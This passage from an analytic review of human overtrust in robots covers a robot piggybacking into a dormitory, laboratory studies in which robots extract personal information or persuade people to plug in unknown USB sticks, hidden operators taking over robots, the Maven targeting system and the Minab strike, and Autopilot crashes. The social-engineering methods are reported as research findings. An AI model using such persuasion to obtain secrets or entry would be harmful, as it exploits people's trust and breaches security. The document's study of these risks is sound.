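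To detect an imitation, people would have to check whether the robot had permission to enter. Only one of the 108 participants asked about this, according to *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. That person, who was in a group, asked the plain robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

### Why groups let the robot in

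Booth and colleagues suggest that the difference between groups and people alone may be due to groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves and go along with the others. Some groups discussed what to do, but most did not, so there is little evidence that anyone had doubts to suppress. Most groups also had only two people.

A simpler explanation is that a group contains more people who might let the robot in. Suppose that each person would do so 19% of the time, independently of the others, and that one willing person is enough. A pair would then admit the robot 34% of the time, and the average across the study's group sizes would be about 39%. This is well below the observed 71%, but the 19% comes from only 16 people. If the true rate were 30%, groups would admit the robot about 56% of the time, and about one in five repetitions of the experiment would match or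 exceed the observed 10 of 14 groups. Group size alone could therefore explain much of the difference, even if being in a group did not affect anyone's judgement.

People may also feel safer in a group. One student who was alone froze when the robot spoke, then ran to the security guard. Another backed away and used a different door about 20 metres off. A group has less reason to fear a small robot, whatever its members think about the building's safety.

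Novelty is another possible reason. Groups often laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, and many people filmed it. One woman admitted that she had let the cookie robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. But the plain robot was just as new to people who were alone, and most of them walked past it. If novelty matters, it may matter mainly when people have someone to share it with.

Booth and colleagues also consider politeness as an explanation. According to a theory associated with the communication researcher Clifford Nass, people treat machines as social actors, so shutting a door on a robot could feel rude. People certainly find it awkward to refuse other people, and WPI's university security advice, *What is Tailgating?*, warns that most of us avoid confronting a stranger at a door. But 13 of the 16 people who met the plain robot alone did not let it in, so politeness was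 clearly not enough.

People's beliefs about who controlled the robot also suggest that politeness was not the main reason they helped it. Of the 38 participants who thought a person was operating it, 23 spoke to it, compared with 16 of the 49 who thought it was autonomous. Yet those who suspected an operator were not significantly more likely to help. If people had held the door out of courtesy, they should have done so more often when they thought a person was asking. Courtesy may still matter once a request seems legitimate, because refusing a courier is more awkward than ignoring a machine with no obvious purpose.

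### The people who thought of a bomb

In 15 trials, somebody said that the robot might be a bomb, and it still got help in 13 of them (87%). In the other 57 trials, it got help 29 times (51%). Booth and colleagues call this a trend because the difference was not statistically significant after they allowed for the robot's version and for groups (p = 0.078).

In another version of their abstract, however, Booth and colleagues describe people who identified a bomb threat as "just as likely" to open the door as others. Vice's *Would you trust this robot if it gave you a cookie* reports that even people who felt threatened let the robot in. The data are too weak to show that thinking of a bomb made people more helpful, but they don't suggest that it stopped them from helping.

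Even that more modest conclusion depends on when people thought of the bomb. The researchers counted remarks made to the robot together with those made in the interview afterwards, and do not report how many people mentioned the danger before opening the door. Some people may have thought of a bomb only when a researcher asked them about the robot they had just let in.

The questions may have made this more likely. According to the article's description of its methods, the researchers asked people who had helped what "concerns or hesitations" they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question invites a list of worries, while a single reason is enough to answer the second. A person who walked past because the robot seemed pointless had no particular reason to bring up bombs. (The results section suggests that everyone answered both questions.)

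In 18 trials, people declined the interview, so the researchers could record a mention of a bomb only if someone had made it to the robot. Six of these trials were among the 11 in which the robot asked to leave, and people helped it in less than half of those 11. The missing interviews probably lowered the 51% figure for trials in which no one mentioned a bomb.

The 87% is also a share of trials, not of people, since it combines eight individuals and seven groups. In a group, the person who thought of a bomb may not have been the one who held the door.

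Booth and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, in which participants may have assumed that somebody else, such as the guard on duty, would deal with the danger. No participant gave this as a reason, though it would explain why seven of the eight people who were alone also helped. Alternatively, people may have mentioned a bomb as a remote possibility without taking it seriously enough to act on it. In the eight trials in which someone suspected a prank, the robot got help only three times. If these remarks reflected how much danger people saw, a suspected prank should have deterred them less than a suspected bomb.

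### Whether opening the door was overtrust

People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were also more likely to help the robot. The correlation was 0.38 (p = 0.005), so stated trust accounts for about 15% of the variation in helping. Participants rated their trust after the encounter, so some may have inferred it from whether they had just helped.

Stated trust also does not explain the largest effect in the experiment. People who met the plain robot alone at the entrance rated their trust at 3.10 out of 5 on average, and those who met the cookie robot rated theirs at 3.06, but the cookie robot got in four times as often. Men reported more trust than women (3.52 against 2.74), but gender had no detectable effect on helping. The trust question was about autonomous systems in general, so the disguise could have made people trust this particular robot without changing their answers.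 The researchers did not ask people how likely they thought the robot was to cause harm, which would have been the best evidence of overtrust.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust. Their total therefore includes the woman who wanted a video, although she may have judged the danger correctly and cared more about the video. It would also include anyone who correctly guessed that a small robot outside a Harvard dormitory was part of a student's project.

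A dormitory can be easy for a robot to enter even if most people who pass it alone would not let it in. If each of them has a 19% chance of admitting the robot, and nobody reports it, the chance that at least one of ten will let it in is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%.

### Robots or doors

Human intruders also easily get through locked doors. Between December 1998 and April 1999, investigators from the US Department of Transportation tested security at eight major airports. They followed employees into secure areas in 71 of 75 attempts (95%), according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*. Booth and colleagues cite the same figure, but their source, a report from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, contains only the total for all methods of entry, 117 of 173.

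The 95% is not directly comparable with the results at Harvard. A person can catch a closing door, so the testers could get in if employees did nothing, whereas the robot needed somebody to hold the door. Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that most of the entries that led testers onto aircraft would have failed if employees had followed the rules, for example by making sure doors closed behind them or challenging people who followed them. The airport employees were also at work, not on their way home. Still, the tests show that human intruders also get in very often.

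People give strangers their keys as well as access to buildings. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, an article from a British centre for security research, describes an experiment in which a stranger visited employees in their offices and asked for their electronic keys. Of those who had received no warning, 59% handed them over, although only 3% of academics in a separate survey said they would. Surveys about robots may be just as misleading. The survey by Weerawardhana and colleagues, for instance, may greatly understate how many people would hand a robot their identity document in person.

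Booth and colleagues did not test how people respond to a human stranger making the same request at the same door, with and without the cookies, so their experiment cannot show whether people trust robots in particular. They knew of no research on how often human piggybacking succeeds in dormitories. They suggest testing whether groups also admit human strangers more readily than people alone do. A box of cookies would probably help a human courier get in too, in which case the disguise worked mostly because people let deliveries in.

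The airport tests also suggest that better access control can help even if people's view of the intruder doesn't change. Federal Aviation Administration testers got into secure areas in 56% of attempts in spring 1999, 40% the following winter and 32% in February 2000, as the agency demanded corrections such as guards at doors. The set of airports varied, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) still found weaknesses at access points.

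A human intruder who fails may be caught, while someone who operates a robot from a distance risks little more than losing the machine. Remote attackers can therefore tolerate more failed attempts.

### Delivery robots since 2016

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment at a locked door. The closest work concerns robots that need help with legitimate tasks. For *Now I need help!*, Liebner, Scheidig and Gross (2019) built an office robot that carries mail and asks passersby to open doors or operate the lift. They tested it on 20 people who had received no instructions about it, and with their help it could get through doors and use lifts. But the researchers had sent these people past the robot, and no one had to decide whether it was allowed in.

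Requests like these may soon be common. Serve Robotics has 2,000 delivery robots in 20 cities, according to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026). The robots cannot open doors or press lift buttons, so the company has built a prototype that asks people for help. In the company's promotional video, the robot asks a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing. A genuine delivery robot at a locked door would have to make much the same request as Booth's robot did.

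*With a little help of humans* describes volunteers in Tallinn, Estonia, who helped commercial delivery robots without being asked. But when Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put an "on delivery" sign on a robot and staged situations in which it got stuck in public places, most passersby walked on without paying much attention. Adding a waving flag did not significantly increase engagement, so the researchers also tested a beep. This robot did not ask for help aloud, and people had to bend down and look through a pair of lenses to read its request. The cookie robot's success may therefore have depended on its spoken request as well as its appearance.

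Reactions on the street suggest that delivery robots lose their novelty in some places but not everywhere. *Arlington's new delivery robots prompt mix of curiosity, annoyance from locals* (Egitto, 2026) reports that the robots mostly drew curious glances and photographs when they arrived in Arlington, Virginia. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes one area where almost nobody stopped to look at the robots, and another where pedestrians casually opened the lids of robots waiting outside restaurants for orders. Restaurant staff felt more comfortable with the robots than with human delivery drivers.

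None of these studies shows whether people now admit robots more or less readily than in 2016. If people helped mainly because the robot was novel, familiarity should make them less likely to hold the door. If they helped mainly because it seemed legitimate, residents should now admit a courier robot more readily, because they have seen many real ones. Booth and colleagues add that a publicised break-in by a robot would probably make people more careful. The robot got in on 37 of its 61 attempts despite the email about thieves, but that email warned only about people.

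## Laboratory studies of robots that ask for secrets or stand guard

A robot can breach security without getting through a locked door, because the people inside may hand over what an intruder would want. Social engineering means getting access or information by influencing people instead of breaking technical defences. Postnikoff and Goldberg argued in *Robot Social Engineering* (2018) that robots could already do this, since they can persuade, command obedience and lie. In a 2020 thesis with the same title, Postnikoff counts the dormitory study among the attacks that researchers have already carried out.

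Laboratory experiments support the claim that such attacks can work. Most people answered a robot's personal questions, and many carried out requests that broke rules. It is less clear that they trusted the robot too much, because they had good reasons to feel safe and nobody tested whether a human asker could have obtained as much. Research on robot guards has mostly measured attitudes, and attitudes alone cannot show overtrust.

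### Personal questions and a gamble

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, modelled an experiment on the methods of human social engineers, who gather information, win the target's trust and then exploit it. In Italy, 61 adults each spent time alone with iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, in a room furnished like a playroom. They knew that they would search for five hidden eggs and could win €7.50 by finding them all within 20 minutes, but not that the robot would talk to them first.

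Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the fullest account of what happened. The robot first chatted with each person for three to five minutes, with an experimenter controlling when it spoke, and mixed in questions about their family, work and background. Many resembled the security questions used to reset website passwords. During the hunt, the robot offered hints, all correct. When someone had found the fifth egg, the robot proposed a gamble and encouraged them to take it. They would have three extra minutes to find a sixth egg, and would double their prize if they succeeded or lose it if they failed.

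Of the 61 participants, 92% answered every question. The rest appear to be three who declined a few questions and two who had started looking for eggs when the robot began to talk. All 37 people who found the five eggs accepted the gamble, and 21 of them lost.

The robot asked its questions before the hunt, so trust that developed during the hunt cannot explain why people answered a robot they had met minutes earlier. They rated the questions as not very intrusive (2.4 out of 7) and said they would have given a person the same answers (6.6 out of 7). If so, they were no more careless with the robot than they would have been with a friendly stranger.

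Five participants said they were more open with the robot because a machine has no hidden motives or prejudices. This mistake could lead to overtrust, since whoever controls the robot or reads its recordings may have motives of their own. Some also thought the robot would behave ethically because someone ethical had programmed it, much as people in the staged fire believed nobody would program a robot to mislead them. In the laboratory they were right to feel safe, because the researchers had promised in writing to keep their data confidential. Aroyo replies that real social engineers also approach people where they feel safe, such as at home or in the office. That is a good reason to expect the method to work elsewhere, but people outside a laboratory have no promise of confidentiality and might answer fewer questions.

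The gamble is weaker evidence, because someone who had just found five eggs with the help of a reliable robot could reasonably expect to find a sixth, and some participants said they were happy just to continue playing. Gambling was profitable on average only if the chance of finding the sixth egg was above one half. In fact, 16 of the 37 found it, so the gamble was worth about €6.50 on average, €1 less than the prize they already had. Everyone received €15 in the end.

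It is also unclear how many people the robot persuaded, because no group received the same offer without encouragement. Afterwards, 23 of the 37 said the robot had influenced their decision. On average, though, people accepted about a second before it finished speaking, and the encouragement came in its last sentence. Its words also appeared on a screen, so some people may have read that sentence before hearing it.

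Aroyo's other signs of growing trust also have explanations other than overtrust. People almost always searched where the robot pointed. By the fifth egg, everyone who found nothing there went back for another hint instead of searching elsewhere. Every hint was correct, so people had good reason to rely on the robot. People also moved from about 1.5 metres away to 0.6 metres during the conversation, but the robot had asked them to come closer so that it could see and hear them.

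More surprisingly, people who gambled and lost felt closer to the robot afterwards, while the winners' feelings did not change significantly. Aroyo suggests that the losers empathised with a robot that looked like a child. However, the groups were small, so chance could explain why the change was significant in only one of them. It is safer to conclude only that losing the prize after taking the robot's suggestion did not turn people against it.

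### Three small studies in Ghent

In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) tried three kinds of social engineering with Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to interact with people. An operator steered it remotely and spoke through it in an altered voice.

The first study is a closer follow-up to the dormitory experiment than the later work on delivery robots. The robot Pepper waited by a secured door in a Belgian building that housed a library and a research institute, and asked people to hold the door open. Staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Of the roughly 20 people who met Pepper in its normal appearance, 40% let it in, 40% ignored it, and four staff members challenged it and refused. In about a dozen encounters at lunchtime when Pepper carried a pizza, people let it in every time.

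If the counts were 8 of 20 and 12 of 12, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But the researchers changed the time of day along with the disguise, and the pizza gave people a practical reason to help, because the robot's hands were full. The result agrees with the dormitory study's finding that apparent legitimacy matters, but it does not show which part of the disguise was responsible.

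In the second study, five people talked to Pepper, believing they were evaluating its conversational Dutch. The robot obtained about one item of personal information per minute. A human operator held the conversation, so the result shows what a person can learn by speaking through a robot, but provides little evidence of how well a robot could do alone.

In the third, the robot gave four people recruited in a library a list of office chores, two of which posed a security risk. All four plugged an unfamiliar USB stick into a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope. Wolfert and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the experimenter's authority may have made people more willing to obey the robot. Even if only half of all people would plug in the stick, all four people in a group this size would do so about one time in 16.

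Tony Belpaeme, one of the Ghent researchers, says that people tend to overlook these risks because they assume the robot is benevolent, according to Kaspersky (2019), a security company that worked with the researchers. That would be overtrust, but the studies recorded what people did, not how dangerous they thought it was. Belpaeme also says that more humanlike robots are generally more persuasive. The Ghent studies could not test this because they used only one robot, and humanlike form had made little difference in the simulated drone strikes.

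### Requests that people thought were wrong

People sometimes do what a robot asks even when they think they should not. In a second experiment in the thesis, Aroyo used an android built to look exactly like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor of robotics. Participants in Japan believed they were evaluating the android as a teacher. During the session it made 14 increasingly improper requests. It asked for a photograph despite signs forbidding photography, and later asked participants to enter an area the experimenter had declared off limits, delete records, and shred papers marked confidential.

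Aroyo analysed the behaviour of 16 people. Each request earned a full point if the person obeyed at once, less if the robot had to insist, and nothing if the person never obeyed. People averaged 90% of the possible points on requests the group considered socially appropriate, and 75% on those it considered inappropriate. When Aroyo used each person's own view of what was appropriate, the figures were 89% and 82%. This second difference was not significant, but with so few people the result does not show that they obeyed both kinds of request equally.

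These participants' ratings of the robot's integrity fell over the session while their rapport with it increased, so they did not simply believe that it was honest. Some said they could blame the robot if anything went wrong. A person who reasons this way may see the risk clearly but expect someone else to bear it. As in the dormitory, such behaviour is a security problem even when it isn't overtrust. It may also be hard to discover, because nine of the 16 kept the robot's secret when the experimenter interviewed them.

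Aroyo did not test a robot with an unknown face or a human teacher who made the same requests, so the experiment does not show that the professor's authority carried over to the android.

In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In 2022 they asked students in a university library to follow a robot and deliver the packages it carried. One route ended at an emergency exit with a sign warning of an alarm, and nobody opened the door. The researchers conclude that people did not overtrust the robot. However, the robot could only make sounds, and participants did not understand that they were meant to open the door, so leaving it closed was not a refusal. Some waited for a signal, and one pair explained that they were "trusting the technology".

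Another stop on the route gives better evidence of caution. The robot stopped outside a room that looked private, and nine of 11 people who were alone left an unlabelled package on the floor outside. When the packages carried the name of an office or its occupant, five of seven people went in. The label showed where the package belonged and made entering seem permitted, but a dishonest sender could write the same label.

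### Obeying and rating robot guards

A robot guard gives orders instead of asking favours, and people may obey it without trusting it. *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017) studied how people respond to the authority of a robot security guard. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams continued this work with a field experiment using a PR2 research robot, and examined how obedience relates to the aggression and authority that people perceive in it. Someone who turns back because a guard seems aggressive may expect it to hurt them. If the robot is harmless, that person has overestimated the danger rather than underestimated it.

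A robot can also have authority without a uniform or a threat. Postnikoff describes an experiment by Cormier and colleagues in which a robot told people to keep doing a deliberately tedious job, renaming computer files. 46% of them continued for the full 80 minutes, and 10 of 13 rated the robot as a legitimate authority. Those who continued risked little more than boredom, so this is also evidence of compliance rather than overtrust.

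Overtrust in a robot guard would more often mean neglect, for example if staff stop checking badges because the robot does it. To observe this in an experiment, researchers would need people to depend on a guard that sometimes fails. In several studies, they have instead asked people what they think of a robot guard.

*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) examined how a robot's reliability and stated social intent affect trust, perceived trustworthiness and people's willingness to endorse its use. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a two-minute video of a robot with the authority and ability to harm a human, then asked them to rate their trust in it and their desire to see such robots in public and military settings. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024)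 asked 340 people similar questions about a robot that varied in benevolence and in its authority to make decisions.

Such ratings can help predict whether the public will accept robot guards, but they cannot show overtrust. A person who rates a robot in a video accepts no risk from it, and a high rating may be correct if the robot is reliable. Claims about a robot's intent need a stricter test, because a hostile operator can just as easily have a robot announce good intentions. Researchers could pair the same reassuring statement with a safe robot and an unsafe one, and see whether people take fewer precautions around both.

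### A robot that judges threats

Some security robots would advise a human partner on whether a place is dangerous. In a 2022 experiment, 118 psychology students travelled through a simulated city ahead of a convoy and stopped at 24 scenes. At each, a robot reported whether it had found a threat. For half of the students, it explained its verdicts with physical evidence, such as an X-ray image of a weapon. For the rest, it claimed to read people's emotions and intentions from signs such as their voices or facial temperature.

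The researchers expected the physical explanations to make people see the robot as an advanced tool, and the psychological ones to make it seem more like a human teammate. Average trust was about 3.5 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the two groups. Trust depended much more on whether the robot's verdict matched the visible danger, such as broken windows and angry gestures. It was about 4 when the verdict matched and about 2.5 when it did not.

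This is broadly how a sensible person should respond. Suppose that a robot is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a threat. In a calm street where the chance of a threat is 5%, its warning will be correct only 32% of the time:

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.32.

In a street where the chance of a threat is already 70%, the same warning will be correct 95% of the time, so the students were right to trust warnings more when they fitted the scene. But the students never learned how accurate the robot was or how common threats were, so the experiment cannot show whether a rating of 2.5 or 4 was too high. They also rated only how willing they were to act on the robot's advice, whereas participants in the simulated drone strikes had to make a decision.

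The distinction between tool and teammate mattered more for individual differences in trust. Among students whose robot claimed to read people, those who thought it was making psychological judgements trusted it more (a correlation of 0.50). The correlation for the other robot was only 0.09. The researchers used these ratings of psychological judgement to infer whether people saw the robot as a tool or a teammate. The explanations had shifted the ratings only from 2.8 to 3.2 out of 5, so the two groups may not have seen their robots very differently.

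Equal trust in the two robots could be a mistake if machines are worse at reading people than at detecting weapons. In another of Aroyo's experiments, a system for iCub detected lies with 75% accuracy. If a security robot judged both hostile and harmless people with that accuracy, and one person in 100 was hostile, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. A partner who treated each alarm as probably right would be overtrusting the robot.

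Research on related systems often leaves out the people who use them. Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi (2025), in *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies*, looked for studies of AI systems that help people understand what is happening around them in security and safety work. They discarded 95 of the 135 articles left after a first screening because those articles evaluated the AI without assessing how people used it.

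### When someone else controls the robot

Security differs from the other contexts because a robot's purpose can change while its appearance and skills stay the same. Postnikoff points out that an attacker can take over a robot completely while it still seems autonomous. The attacker then gains the robot's existing relationships and social position, which a human impostor would have to build or fake. The deception works best if the robot behaves as usual, since people may investigate a robot that enters places it has always avoided.

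People may find it hard to tell that someone is controlling a robot. A hidden operator controlled the library robot throughout, but people who heard it speak were less likely to suspect this than those who heard only sounds (2.3 against 3.4 out of 5). They also agreed more strongly that it wanted what was best for them (4.3 against 3.4). These figures come from only 25 questionnaires, and the first difference could be due to chance. If it is real, speech makes a robot easier to understand but also makes people less likely to realize that it has an operator.

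People may also misjudge what an attacker could learn through a robot, so someone who would never discuss a password with a robot might still type it in front of one. Wolfert and colleagues cite work showing that hackers can watch through Pepper's cameras, and Postnikoff describes a study in which most participants were surprised that a robot could see behind itself.

A robot's good record offers little protection against a takeover. For example, an office robot might make an accidental mistake on one delivery in 1,000, causing a loss of 10 units each time. On one delivery in 100,000, an attacker might control it and cause a loss of 100,000 units.

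- Honest mistakes have an expected loss of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 per delivery.
- Takeovers have an expected loss of 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1 per delivery.

An employee who has watched the robot for years may estimate its overall failure rate almost perfectly, at about one in 1,000. But if every failure so far has been a misplaced parcel, the employee will probably expect the next one to cause a loss of 10 units too, and will underestimate the risk about a hundredfold. More months of reliable service might even increase the possible loss, if the office responds by giving the robot access to more rooms.

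## Evidence from automated systems in use

As of late 2026, no published account appears to describe a robot leading people out of a real fire. Evidence on whether people follow guidance robots therefore comes entirely from experiments, and researchers cannot compare how people behave in a staged fire with how they behave in a real one. This gap may last, because fires are rare in any one building and a robot can help only if it is already there.

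There are records of everyday use in decision support and security, but the machines often differ from those in the experiments. The most serious case in decision support involves targeting software. The largest record of people relying on a moving machine is about cars.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then proposes which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. It can also suggest targets (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Its role therefore resembles that of the adviser in the simulated drone strikes, but it has no body and serves a large organisation instead of one person.

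The United States used Maven from the first day of the war on Iran, 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That day a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN-appointed investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts reach 175.

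The missile was almost certainly American. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. The UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the mistake was the choice of target, not a stray missile. The White House rejected the UN report, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

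Several press accounts agree that US records still described the site as military, but AI's role is much less certain. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but that no one saw the analyst's note.

The main evidence of over-reliance comes from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline mentions only AI. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for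 the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists before the war. They thought the compound had probably been on such a list for years, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software that draws on an old list will repeat the list's mistakes.

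Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets and only helps identify points of interest.

### Whether the staff overtrusted Maven

If some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, they trusted it to do something it did not do, and they would have underestimated the chance of a mistaken strike. This is better evidence of overtrust than the speed of the campaign, because it concerns what people believed. But Bloomberg's account, as Erfan retells it, does not establish that these people handled the Minab target, or that they would otherwise have checked the records themselves.

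Time pressure is another possible explanation, since someone who approves a target because there is no time to check it may not particularly trust the software. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this was not the time available for each review, because staff worked in parallel and had prepared many targets in advance. The former officials O'Connor cites thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may be unable to keep up.

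The staff cuts could also explain the error without any overtrust. According to Erfan, the Central Command team responsible for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the Minab site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with a 2015 US attack on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. That attack came before Project Maven began in 2017, so the military could make such mistakes without Maven, but the comparison does not show whether Maven made the Minab error more likely.

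Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision at Minab. Human approval may satisfy a legal duty of oversight, but it doesn't rule out overtrust. Participants in the simulated drone strikes also made the final decisions, and they usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

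Maven's accuracy figures suggest that deferring to it could be a mistake in some tasks. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. If their errors are independent, Maven is right and the analyst wrong in 0.60 × 0.16 = 9.6% of cases, while the analyst is right and Maven wrong in 0.84 × 0.40 = 33.6%. So when only one of them is right, it is Maven about 22% of the time. These figures may be out of date, and they do not describe the error at Minab, which came from an old record of a building's use.

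Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. This finding is relevant to whether the technology makes strikes safer, but it does not show how much its users trusted its output.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of these points. Its inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

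After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A second check helps only if people keep doing the first one carefully. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of stale records and the software independently catches 80%. Together they catch 98%. If reviewers relax because of the software and catch only 40%, the combined figure falls to 88%, below the 90% that reviewers caught alone.

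### Crashes with driver assistance

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Autopilot that covered 956 crashes. NHTSA excluded about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, and divided the remaining 467 into three groups.

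| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something, although an attentive driver could have avoided or softened the crash | 211 |
| The car left the road where the surface was slippery | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA also found 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten or more. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust was poorly calibrated.

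Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received it. In October 2025 the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that the company's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, ran red lights and broke other traffic laws. This inquiry mainly concerns the system's errors, though the harm they cause depends partly on whether drivers are ready to correct them.

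A second US agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, examines individual accidents in more depth. In 2018 a driver died in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his car into a barrier beside a motorway. The Board concluded in 2020 that the system had reached its limits. It found that the driver had failed to respond because a game on his phone had probably distracted him and he relied too much on Autopilot. It added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had encouraged his inattention.

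The Board thus gave inattention, over-reliance and poor design as parts of one explanation. Distraction explains why the driver did not see the barrier, over-reliance may explain why he felt able to look away, and the design explains why the car let him. Different evidence supports each part:

| Explanation | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Phone records, video of the driver, no braking or steering although the hazard was in plain view |
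| Overtrust | What the driver said or wrote about the system, long periods without touching the wheel, use on roads for which the manual advises against it |
| Poor design | The same behaviour in many drivers, weak or late warnings, a system that works on roads it cannot handle |

Overtrust is the hardest of these to establish, because a car's log records how the driver used the wheel and pedals but not what the driver believed about the system. People also look at their phones in cars that have no automation, so before attributing a glance to overtrust, an investigator would want to know whether the same driver looked away less when the system was off.

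The driver in the Mountain View case had complained that Autopilot had previously steered towards the same barrier, so he cannot have thought the system infallible. If he overtrusted it, he underestimated the chance that the fault would recur on that journey or that he would miss it. Unlike the robot that got lost before the staged fire, his car had already failed at the task he was relying on it to do.

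Drivers' own statements can help identify overtrust, but they often come after somebody has been hurt. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. This is close to a description of overtrust, but he also had a reason to share the blame. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

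### Patrol and delivery robots in public places

Patrol and delivery robots have no comparable official record, and most of the known incidents come from news reports. One of the clearest cases of misplaced reliance occurred in a park in Huntington Park, California. NBC News reported in 2019 that a woman who saw a fight ran to a patrol robot labelled as police and pressed its emergency button. The robot told her to step out of the way and later continued along its route. Its calls did not yet go to the police department, and someone else had to phone for help.

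The woman relied on the robot for a function it did not have, and the delay could have been serious. Her belief was still reasonable, because the robot had police markings and an emergency button. Given what she could have known, the fault lay with whoever put the robot in the park before the button worked.

In September 2022, a delivery robot in Los Angeles drove up to police tape around a suspected crime scene near a high school. A bystander lifted the tape and the robot went through. Its operator, Serve Robotics, said that a human supervisor had failed to follow the company's rules for such scenes. As at the dormitory door, a person let a robot into a restricted area, apparently because it seemed to be on its way somewhere. The bystander may not have thought about risk at all, and the threat at the school turned out to be a hoax.

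Some people have treated security robots with hostility. In 2017 police in Mountain View arrested a man accused of knocking over a patrol robot in a car park. Later that year an animal charity in San Francisco stopped using a similar robot outside its building, where homeless people had camped. The charity said people had covered the robot with a tarpaulin, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

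The people who carried out these attacks did not necessarily distrust the robots in the sense of doubting that they worked. Someone who covers a patrol robot's cameras may do so because they believe it works well and object to its purpose. A handful of incidents also cannot show whether deference or hostility is more common, because the news seldom covers robots that people simply walk past.

### What parents expect of a healthcare robot

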